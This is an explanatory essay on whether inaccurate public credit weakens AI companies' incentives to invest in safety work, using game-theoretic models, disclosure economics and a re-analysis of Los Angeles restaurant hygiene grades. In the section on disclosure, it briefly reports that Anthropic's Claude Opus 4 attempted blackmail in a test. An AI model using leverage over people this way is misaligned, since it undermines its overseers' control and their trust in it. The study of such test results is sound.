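# Inaccurate public credit for AI safety work and companies' incentives to invest in it

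## How public credit could pay for safety work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend some of their money and staff time on safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, training them to refuse harmful requests, guarding them against theft and watching for misuse after release. Little of this brings in revenue directly, but it may benefit a company by making outsiders think better of it. Public credit is the gain in reputation, business or favourable government treatment that a company gets when outsiders see it as safe, and blame is the corresponding loss when they see it as unsafe. Outsiders may praise a company that does little or overlook one that does a great deal. If such mistakes are common, companies may have less reason to invest in safety.

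A handful of companies build the most capable models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, covers nine of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### What safety work costs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early statement of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that wants a safe system has to pay for data, testing and research that a careless rival can skip. It may also have to turn down business, for instance by refusing to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. Safety work also takes time, which matters when the first company to market can lock in users and secure scarce chips and researchers. The three concede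 that it is uncertain whether AI rewards the first mover this much, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait to see what regulators do. If the advantage is small, a company loses little by taking the time to test carefully.

Recent events give some idea of how much safety work can cost. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while staff tightened the security of its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no dollar figure. It puts automated monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing used by the models being monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were by then taking steps such as slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first,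 though neither was stopping.

Competition makes the cost of safety work harder to bear. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs to avoid falling behind. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, because if every company cuts testing, each ends up with a riskier product and about the same place in the race as before.

### The market, liability and regulation

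Drug companies also gain from speed, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that three kinds of pressure in older industries make companies bear the consequences of their own failures.

The market gives companies one reason to invest in safety. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else, and a bad release hurts the maker's reputation. For this to produce the right amount of safety, the company must know how safe its product is, and buyers must both know and care. Even then, the company has too little reason to prevent harm to people who never bought the product. It may also fail to collect the full value of its safety work from its buyers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. The company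 may spend too little on everyday safety because its fees capture only part of the benefit to those businesses.

Liability, the threat of lawsuits, is growing. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs against OpenAI in one week of October. It is less clear how well the courts can handle AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that model developers, application builders and users all share responsibility.

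Regulation, the remaining source of pressure, is recent. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires companies to be transparent about their safety policies and about incidents. These laws already shape what companies write. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of covered models from both laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged it too early to tell whether such rules reduce actual harm.

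Public credit works mainly through the market, but it also affects the other two. A government's opinion of a company may influence whether it gives the company contracts, investigates it, or leaves it alone.

### Why outsiders judge at second hand

A customer cannot tell whether a chatbot is safe by looking at it. Askell and colleagues compare this problem to that of aviation software, which no passenger could evaluate, and add that the workings of a neural network are notoriously hard even for specialists to explain. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way for buyers to judge safety if failures are rare and very large.

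Economists call a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons", after the slang for a defective used car. Sellers of good products struggle because buyers will not pay extra for quality they can't confirm. Erlei, Cau and colleagues created a small market of this kind in the laboratory (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, 2026). Over ten rounds, participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could let one of ten AI systems, some of them bad, make the decision. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly from experience. When the experimenters showed an accuracy score for each system, participants avoided most of the bad ones, even though the score left out half of what made a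 system good. This benefit shrank as the number of bad systems grew.

That result is encouraging for public grades, but the experiment concerned accuracy, which users soon discover for themselves. Someone who never asks a chatbot about explosives won't learn how it answers such questions, however long they use it.

So buyers rely on journalists, officials and scorecard publishers to look on their behalf. Scorecards grade several AI companies or models on safety or transparency. But developers know what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests, and these intermediaries never see much of that information. They depend largely on what the company chooses to publish, and two kinds of document matter most.

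A system card (or model card) is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and known problems. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm counts as "Critical", and the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Anthropic wrote the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

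Documents of this sort are visible safety work, which outsiders can check. Other examples are policies, published tests and public refusals. Hidden safety work, such as internal security, monitoring and the time given to testing, is hard for outsiders to check. A single project can include both kinds. For example, a company can publish a test result without anyone outside knowing whether its staff had three weeks or three days for the test.

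The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its grades are limited by what companies disclose. It cannot assess how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely publish that figure, and it has to assume that official company reports are true. Companies may also have good reasons for secrecy. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that publishing a defence can help attackers get around it, and that some safety research also makes models more capable, so rivals would gain from reading it.

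### Four links between safety work and its reward

For public credit to pay for safety work, four things have to happen.

1. Observation: outsiders see the safety work, or reliable signs of it.
2. Reward: they act on what they see, by buying, praising, hiring on or granting favours.
3. Size: the reward is large enough to matter against the cost.
4. Response: the company notices the reward and does more of the work that earned it.

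Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a chatbot to banks. Alder spends $30 million and eight weeks on testing and on security against theft. Birch runs a quick check, publishes a polished sixty-page safety policy and releases its chatbot immediately.

Observation fails if reporters cannot see Alder's security work, so they read Birch's policy and call Birch the careful company. If reporters get it right, a purchasing manager at a bank may read the article, agree with it and still renew the contract with Birch because the bank's staff already know how to use its software. Alder then gets no reward. If a few banks do switch and bring Alder $4 million in profit, $26 million of the cost is still uncovered, not counting the eight weeks. Even if the new banks bring in $50 million, Alder's managers might attribute the gain to a price cut and trim the testing budget. Or they might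 understand exactly why the banks came, but decide that a sixty-page policy would attract the next ones for less.

The chain is a shortened form of the "action cycle" that Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, based on eight American laws that require organisations to disclose information about themselves. In their cycle, users must consider the new information and change what they do, and the discloser must then notice the change and react. They distinguish policies that have effects from policies that are effective. A shopper who reads a new label and chooses biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat has responded to the information, but not in a way that prevents heart disease. Alder's switch from testing to policy-writing would be an effect of that kind.

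*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Its cases suggest that people use information when it bears on something they want, reaches them when they are choosing and is easy to understand. Disclosure about AI starts from a weaker position than most of these cases, where laws compelled companies to report comparable facts in a set format. AI companies volunteer many of the facts behind their reputations.

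According to the 2004 paper, companies often act before the public does, which makes the chain less fragile than it looks. American manufacturers, for example, promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out. A company that expects credit or blame may therefore change its conduct even if no customer has yet acted, as long as it believes outsiders will eventually see what it did.

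The links sometimes hold for AI. In May 2024 a Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. The answer spread on social media and then in the press, and Google adjusted the feature. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) open *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* with this case, then model when press coverage can make safe development profitable. In their model, it does so only if the coverage is accurate enough and the costs are low enough. The glue error was about as easy to observe as any could be, because anyone could see that the answer was wrong.

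### Noise and bias

Credit accuracy is how well public judgements distinguish companies that do the safety work from those that do not. These judgements can be wrong in two ways, and what more information could fix depends on which kind of error it is.

Noise is random error, as likely to help a company as to hurt it. If twenty reviewers each try a few dozen questions on both chatbots, some will happen to get a bad answer from Alder and some from Birch, so any single review may rank the two wrongly. These errors will mostly cancel out across the twenty reviews.

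Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. If all twenty reviewers have heard of Birch and give it the benefit of the doubt, adding two hundred reviewers with the same habit will not help. Some biases favour famous companies. Others favour published documents and may do a different kind of damage, because a company could move money from security into reports without cutting its safety budget. Another bias works against candour. Suppose Alder finds a flaw in its model and describes it in the system card, while Birch has the same flaw and says nothing. The headlines will be about Alder. The disclosure penalty is the blame a company draws for publishing a problem that silent competitors may share.

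### Employees, investors and other motives

Researchers and investors can also give companies credit for safety work. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract the best researchers as well as buyers. Investors have reason to care about safety because an accident or a lawsuit could cost them money. Both groups may judge a company differently from the public. An engineer who works at Alder, or has friends there, probably knows whether the testing was serious, and large investors can ask questions in private that the public can't. Safety work hidden from the public may therefore still earn some credit from a small audience.

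Companies also have reasons to invest in safety that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Some safety work makes the product better. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Other work protects the company's own systems, as OpenAI's new security controls do. Founders and staff may also care about the result. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety framework, it said it had wanted the original to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, making safeguards a condition of launching a model. It said the policy had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons content. The announcement also describes the hope of a "race to the top", in which rivals would feel pressure to match Anthropic's standards, and that effect does depend on others noticing the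 work.

These other motives make the effect of inaccurate credit hard to isolate. A company that spends heavily on safety while the press ignores it may do so because the work is useful or because it believes in the work, and it might have spent the same amount however much praise it received. Inaccurate credit is more likely to affect work that companies have no such other motive to do. Of the 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues collected from January 2022 to July 2024, 39% were about better use of human feedback. Only one created small examples of deceptive or otherwise worrying AI behaviour to study, and none dealt specifically with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. The three researchers did not expect companies' incentives to pursue either topic to increase much, though their count could not include unpublished work.

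## What formal models say about inaccurate credit

Inaccurate credit reduces safety work only if it narrows the gap between what careful and careless companies can expect to earn. Game theorists and economists have built models that help to identify which errors narrow that gap and which don't. Nobody has fitted these models to data on AI companies, so they cannot show how much safety work the industry is losing, but they do show which facts about public opinion would be worth measuring.

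### Careful and careless media

The model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues has two populations, companies that make AI products and people who might use them. In each round, one user meets one company. The company has either made its product safe, at an extra cost c, or left it unsafe. If the user adopts the product, the company gains b whether or not the product is safe. The user gains from a safe product and loses from an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart.

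Some users adopt everything, some adopt nothing, and the rest follow media recommendations. Careful media investigate companies and judge each one correctly with probability q, and their readers bear the cost of the investigation. Careless media are free, but they judge companies at random and are right half the time. A company's payoffs are as follows.

| The user | A safe company expects | An unsafe company expects | Advantage of being safe |
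|---|---|---|---|
| adopts everything | b − c | b | −c |
| adopts nothing | −c | 0 | −c |
| follows careless media | 0.5b − c | 0.5b | −c |
| follows careful media | qb − c | (1 − q)b | (2q − 1)b − c |

Only the users in the last row give a safe company any more business than an unsafe one. If they make up a share x of all users, the average advantage of being safe is x(2q − 1)b − c. Safety therefore pays only if

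x(2q − 1)b > c.

In one set of simulations, b is 0.4, c is 0.1 and q is 0.9. Each user who follows careful media is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 more to a safe company than to an unsafe one, so x must exceed 0.1/0.32, or about 0.31. If safety costs twice as much, x must exceed about 0.63. If it costs more than 0.32, the condition fails even when every user follows careful media.

A fall in accuracy can raise the required share as much as a rise in cost. With c back at 0.1, cutting q from 0.9 to 0.7 also brings it to about 0.63. Because x, q and b enter the condition as a product, a high value of one can make up for a low value of another. For example, a mediocre outlet that everyone reads may do more for safety than an excellent one with few readers.

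### When the errors are unequal

Careful media in this model are as likely to condemn a safe company as to clear an unsafe one. Real reporters may lean towards leniency or severity. To allow for that, let s be the chance that they call a safe company safe, and u the chance that they call an unsafe company safe. The condition becomes

x(s − u)b > c.

So the incentive depends on the gap between s and u. A lenient outlet might clear 95% of safe companies and 85% of unsafe ones, a gap of 10 percentage points, while a harsh outlet clears 55% and 15%, a gap of 40. With b at 0.4 and every user following the same outlet, being safe brings in an extra 0.04 under the lenient outlet and 0.16 under the harsh one. If safety costs 0.1, only the harsh outlet makes it worthwhile, even though that outlet wrongly condemns nearly half of the safe companies.

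Outlets that praise every company, or blame every company, have a gap of zero and so give companies no reason to be safe. Their accuracy rate can still be high. If 90% of companies are safe, an outlet that calls them all safe is right 90% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to favouritism. Suppose reporters clear a famous company 90% of the time if it is safe and 50% of the time if it isn't, and clear an obscure one 50% and 10% of the time. This is unfair to the obscure company, which may lose so much business that it closes. Yet both companies have the same incentive to be safe, because safety raises each one's chance of being cleared by 40 percentage points. Favouritism weakens the famous company's incentive only if its good name helps it more when it is careless than when it is safe, say with clearance rates of 90% and 85%. To find out whether a bias towards famous companies reduces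 their safety work, a researcher would need to know how far their reputations fall when they cut corners, not just whether their reputations are too high.

### Trust, neglect and collapse

In the model, the share of users who follow careful media changes over time because users copy whichever strategy is doing better. In a second set of simulations, a safe product gives a user a payoff of 0.4, an unsafe one gives −0.8, and following careful media reduces the payoff by 0.05. These payoffs imply that following careful media is worthwhile only when between about 30% and 88% of companies are safe. Below that range users do better by adopting nothing, and above it unsafe products are so rare that users do better by adopting everything and avoiding the 0.05 reduction.

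The result is a cycle. Users turn to careful media, and companies respond by making safe products. Once most products are safe, users stop checking, even though the media are no less accurate than before. Unsafe companies then enter and exploit these users, which makes careful media worth paying for again.

Some populations never reach the cycle and instead collapse to a state where no user adopts anything and no company is safe. Companies then gain nothing by being safe, because there are no users to win, and users gain nothing by adopting, because no company is safe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that starting with half of the companies safe led to cycles, while starting with 45% safe led to collapse. Using the lower safety cost of 0.1, they tried more than 1.1 million starting mixes of users and companies, and 38.6% collapsed. That figure is not the chance of collapse in a real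 market, since the starting mixes need not be equally likely. In simulations with 100 users and 50 companies that sometimes tried a strategy at random, the populations consistently escaped the collapse.

The headline measure of success, the "cooperation rate", is also easy to misread. It averaged 0.54 across all the starting mixes. The rate is the average of the share of companies that are safe and the share of users who adopt, so a market where every product is unsafe and every user adopts would score 0.5.

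The model omits several things that matter for AI. It covers only harm to the person using the product, so it excludes harm to others, such as when a chatbot helps someone build a weapon. Each user follows a single source, and companies are either safe or unsafe. The media make random errors but have no bias, though the researchers list bias as something to add. The evolutionary method is also better suited to a large population of companies that copy one another than to a market in which a handful build the most capable models. *Trust or Check?* (2026) changes one of these features by letting users deal repeatedly with the same developer and choose how often to check its system. That helps with faults that users can notice themselves.

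### Why anyone would investigate

Careful media in this model always investigate. In practice an editor has to decide whether an investigation is worth the money. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treat commentators as a population with interests of their own, and add regulators who can punish unsafe developers. A commentator who investigates pays a cost k and gets the answer right. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p. Correct recommendations earn a commentator a reputational reward R, and wrong ones bring a loss L. If a share f of users follow the commentators' advice, investigating pays only if

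f × p × (R + L) > k.

Suppose every user follows the advice and a guess is wrong half the time. The reward and the loss must then add up to more than 1 if an investigation costs 0.5, and more than 10 if it costs 5.

In Balabanova and colleagues' model, when commentators always investigated developers honestly, users came to trust their advice and developers built safely, even if regulators did nothing. When commentators investigated regulators instead, safe development still depended on regulation. When commentators could choose whether to investigate honestly, factual reporting collapsed if there was little reward for accuracy and little penalty for error, and unsafe development rose. The credit that companies receive therefore depends on how commentators are themselves credited for their judgments. Reputation may be a weak incentive for accuracy in AI, because a commentator loses it for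 a wrong verdict only if somebody discovers the error. If a company's security against theft is poor but no thief has tested it, a reporter who praised it loses no reputation.

The same team had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles. The simulated commentators investigated when the reward was high enough, while the simulated regulators mostly did not regulate. This is weak support for the theory because it shows how two language models respond to payoffs listed in a prompt, and editors may respond differently.

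Rewarding investigators only for what they expose can also backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a scheme in which governments license private regulators and every AI company must use one. The paper warns against paying these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator is vigilant, so the regulator catches nothing and earns no bounty to cover its costs. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. A newspaper that relies on scandals for its income has much the same problem, because it earns nothing from the misconduct it prevents.

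### Observers who discount a noisy signal

In the media models, users who follow an outlet do whatever it recommends, whereas more sophisticated observers would ask how reliable it is. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied managers whose pay depends on what employers believe about their ability. Employers cannot see ability or effort directly, so they update their opinion of a manager based on performance, which depends on ability, effort and luck. Managers work hard to improve that opinion and so raise their future wages.

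For a company, ability becomes its underlying carefulness, effort becomes the safety work it does this year, and performance becomes a public safety score. Let V be the variance in carefulness between companies, and N the variance of the random error in the score. With the normal distributions that Holmstrom assumed, rational observers give a new score the weight

V / (V + N).

If V and N are equal, the weight is one half, so observers raise their estimate by half a point when a company scores one point higher. If N is three times V, the weight is a quarter. Suppose a point of reputation is worth $20 million. Safety work that raises the score by one point then brings in $10 million in the first case and $5 million in the second. If the work costs $8 million, a company will do it only in the first case.

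Observers in this model expect companies to make an effort and allow for it when they read the scores, so on average they are not fooled. Each company makes the effort anyway, because observers would mistake it for a less careful company if its score fell short. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics and found that the results were qualitatively unchanged.

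The weight is also low if observers believe that AI companies are all about equally careful, because V is then small and they attribute most differences in scores to luck. It also falls as a company's record builds up. With V and N equal and carefulness fixed, the first score counts for half of the updated estimate, but the ninth counts for only a tenth. A company with a settled reputation, good or bad, therefore gains little from one more good year. Incentives last longer if carefulness keeps changing, for instance when the management changes, because old scores then become a poor guide to how careful the company is now.

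### When noise does no harm

Holmstrom's result depends on observers discounting the score. If buyers take grades at face value, random errors may not change a company's incentives. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) uses the same reasoning for its simplest pay scheme, a piece rate, which pays a worker a fixed amount per unit of output. Output depends partly on luck, but luck averages zero, so a worker who cares only about average income invests in skill until another unit of output would cost as much as the piece rate, however much luck affects output.

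Suppose each point on a safety grade brings a company $10 million, and the grade is too high or too low by ten points with equal probability. A company with a true score of 60 gets a grade of 70 or 50. If it spends $40 million to raise its true score to 65, it gets 75 or 55. Either way, the improvement adds five points, worth $50 million, so the company makes it. Errors of thirty points would not change that decision. The errors lead some buyers to choose the wrong product, but the company has as much reason to improve as it would under perfect grading.

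Random errors weaken the incentive in the media model but not with the numerical grade above, even though users take both at face value, because the scales differ. On a two-way scale, a reporter can misjudge a safe company only downwards and an unsafe company only upwards, so errors bring the average verdicts for safe and unsafe companies closer together. The numerical grade can be too high or too low. A letter grade is in between, because nobody can overrate a company that deserves the top mark.

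The reward also has to rise steadily with the grade. Suppose instead that a ministry gives a contract to every company with a grade of at least 70. Under perfect grading, a company at 60 can win the contract by improving to 71. If grades are equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low, its chance of the contract is 50% at both 60 and 71, so it gains nothing by improving. But the same errors help to motivate a company at 55 that could reach only 62. Under perfect grading it would miss the contract at either level, while with the errors, improving raises its chance from zero to 50%.

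In the linear model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), noisier grading lowers the value of the reward to a risk-averse company, but by an amount that does not depend on the company's effort. The company is therefore worse off but works just as hard. An employer who sets the reward would respond to the noise by offering weaker incentives. Nobody sets the level of public credit in that way, though a risk-averse company may prefer not to be graded at all.

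A survey that found large random errors in public opinion would therefore not be enough to show that companies have lost their incentive to invest in AI safety. It would also have to show that people discount what they hear, that they sort companies into a few categories, or that rewards depend on passing some threshold.

### Competing to be the safest

Sometimes only a company's rank matters. A bank may want one supplier, or a headline may name one company as the safest. Lazear and Rosen developed the theory of such contests to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills did not triple that day. In their theory, the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone below.

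In the basic version, two equal contestants each choose how much to invest, and the one with the higher output, which is investment plus luck, wins the larger of two prizes. An extra unit of investment earns the difference between the prizes multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. That increase depends on how often luck leaves the contestants nearly tied, since only then can a little more investment decide the result. When luck varies more, near ties between equals are rarer, so the return to investment falls.

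In this example, a company and its rival compete for a $100 million contract, and their safety scores have normally distributed errors. The table shows how much raising its true score by one point is worth to the company, first when it is level with its rival and then when it is 30 points behind.

| Typical error in each score (standard deviation) | Value of a point when level | Value of a point when 30 behind |
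|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $2.8 million | $0.3 million |
| 20 points | $1.4 million | $0.8 million |
| 40 points | $0.7 million | $0.6 million |

When two companies are tied, errors in public credit always weaken their incentive to invest in safety. When one company trails by 30 points, moving from small to medium errors more than doubles its incentive, because it now has a realistic chance of winning. The leader's incentive rises by the same amount, because it can no longer count on winning. Very large errors reduce both incentives again. These figures assume the gap stays at 30 points, but in a full contest it would change as both companies adjusted.

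Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) found in *The Limits of Meritocracy* that ranking contestants too accurately can reduce their total output. When contestants are equally able and each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, a perfectly accurate ranking makes competition so fierce that some give up. When they are very unequal, accuracy discourages the weak and makes the strong complacent. Perfect accuracy may be best only when the differences between contestants are moderate. A more accurate scorecard might therefore push two leading companies to work harder but discourage a company far behind them.

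Variance, the usual statistical measure of noise, also doesn't reliably show which of two rankings will weaken effort more. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compared a pattern in which most errors are small with one in which most are large. The first has the lower variance. With two or three equal contestants, both patterns produced the same effort, but in winner-take-all contests with four or more, the lower-variance pattern produced less. So an estimate of a scorecard's average error may not be enough to predict how companies will respond to it.

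In the tournament model, an employer who runs a noisy contest can restore the incentive by widening the gap between the prizes. The public cannot do this, because the market determines how much a company gains from being seen as the safest. The model also implies that an error cancels out if it affects both contestants equally. Lazear and Rosen give the example of a supervisor who undervalues everyone's work. Similarly, a reporter who distrusts the whole AI industry could still rank its companies correctly, which would preserve the incentive because a contest rewards only rank.

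### Visible work draws effort from hidden work

The models so far include only one kind of safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to concentrate on the basic skills tested. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed on answers to the state test to improve a performance rating.

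The result depends on whether the worker's tasks are substitutes or complements. Tasks are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other more costly, as when both need the same staff, and complements if doing more of one makes the other cheaper. For example, suppose a company does an amount v of visible safety work and an amount h of hidden work, at a total cost of ½v² + ½h² + ½vh. The last term makes the two kinds of work substitutes. The company gains 6 from each unit of hidden work for its own reasons, such as preventing theft of its models. From each unit of visible work, it gains whatever credit the public gives it.

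If the public also gives 6, the company does best with 4 units of each. If the public gives 9, visible work doubles to 8 units and hidden work falls to 2. If it gives 12, the company does 12 units of visible work and no hidden work. Total safety work has then risen from 8 units to 12, so the company can truthfully report that it is doing more.

Changing the last term of the cost to −½vh makes the two kinds of work complements, and the effect on hidden work reverses. When the public's reward rises from 6 to 9, visible work rises from 12 units to 16 and hidden work from 12 to 14. Some AI safety work may be complementary in this way, since a company that builds good tools for a published test can also use them to monitor its models in private. Anthropic assumed something similar when it hoped its published policy would act as a forcing function inside the company. But the two kinds of work are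 substitutes when the same engineers have to choose between writing the report and fixing the security. It isn't obvious which case is more common.

Judging visible work accurately does not solve the problem and may make it worse. If a better scorecard leads observers to trust published policies more, the reward for writing them goes up, and a company with a fixed number of staff has more reason to move some of them from security to policy writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus even for work it can measure perfectly. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time. The homeowner can check the date but not the care taken, so such a reward would produce a faster but worse job.

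A fixed wage works in their model only because people are willing to do some work without a bonus. The corresponding condition for companies is that they have their own reasons to do hidden work. A company without such reasons would do none, so public credit for its published tests could not draw effort away from hidden work.

Another remedy is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could likewise give its security team its own budget that managers cannot divert to publications.

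### What silence should mean

Companies also influence their credit by choosing what to publish. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each company knows its own score and can publish it at no cost but cannot lie about it. Buyers know all this but not which company has which score, so they value any silent company at the average score of all the silent companies.

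If nobody publishes, buyers value every company at 60, so the companies at 80 and 100 publish. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the company at 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, which leads the company at 40 to publish. Only the company at 20 has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers correctly take its silence to mean 20. Economists call this unravelling.

If unravelling worked for AI safety, there could be no disclosure penalty. A company that published a moderate flaw would look better than its silent rivals, because readers would assume the rivals were hiding something worse. In practice, companies that disclose flaws appear to risk looking worse than silent rivals, as Anthropic did in 2025 after reporting that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test. One possible reason is that people do not make this inference, and in laboratory experiments many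 readers have been too trusting of silence. But unravelling can fail even when readers are perfectly rational.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that a company can gain by withholding bad results when buyers don't know whether it has any results to disclose. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have tested their models for some dangerous behaviour. If buyers knew the results, they would value the 25 models that did well at 100 each and the 25 that did badly at 0. The 50 untested models are worth 50 on average. The companies with good results publish them, which leaves a silent group of 50 untested models and 25 bad ones, with an average value of about 33. A company with a bad result therefore stays silent, because its model is valued at about 33 if it does and 0 if it discloses the result.

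Silence protects a company with a bad test result because buyers think it may not have run the test. If 90 of the 100 companies had run the test, only 10 models would be untested, and buyers would value a silent company's model at about 9. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders know which tests a company has run. When a system card does not mention a test for deception, a reader usually cannot tell whether the company skipped the test or withheld a result it disliked.

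Forcing companies to publish every result would stop them hiding bad ones, but it could also discourage testing. In the example with 50 tested models, a company that can hide a bad result expects 100 or 33 from a test, about 67 on average, against 33 if it doesn't test. If it had to publish every result, buyers would know that a silent company had not tested, and would value its model at 50. A test would bring 100 or 0, which is also 50 on average, so the company would have no reason to pay for one unless it meant to fix what it found. The rule could prevent this by also requiring companies to run the test.

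## Evidence from industries where public grades were introduced

Some industries introduced public grades suddenly enough for researchers to compare conduct before and after. Their studies are relevant to three predictions of the models: that inaccurate grades reduce effort, that companies shift effort towards whatever the grades measure, and that companies conceal bad results. The best-known finding, about restaurants in Los Angeles, has not held up well.

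### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, starting in January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants for many years, but now they also issued a card for the window, with an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Display became compulsory immediately in some cities and months later in others.

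*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors came at random times, so Jin and Leslie could compare the sales tax records of restaurants that had grade cards with those of restaurants still waiting for one. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant, and by 0.7% at those with a B. Revenue fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

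Some of the improvement in grades may have come from lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens. Once the cards appeared, a striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most plausible explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

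Jin and Leslie used hospital records to check whether the food had become safer. They estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%, using the rest of California and other digestive illnesses as comparisons. The estimate became very influential. The 2007 book *Full Disclosure* used the Los Angeles cards as its model of a good disclosure policy. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting restaurant grades.

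Ho and colleagues initially believed the result. While planning a trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% effect reliably. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added data on illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records showed that a large salmonella outbreak, mainly from contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was already fading when the grade cards were introduced. The same outbreak hit neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

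| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and found an equally large "effect" there. Food poisoning and other digestive illnesses were also trending in opposite directions in the comparison areas, but the original model treated them as following the same trend. After Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

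In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might also have had benefits across the county border. Such spillovers would not explain why Orange County's rate began to fall in 1996, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of them.

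However, the re-analysis does not prove that the cards failed. Its central estimate for compulsory cards is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% in admissions to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. There is still good evidence that customers rewarded hygiene, which they had previously ignored, and weaker evidence that restaurants improved it.

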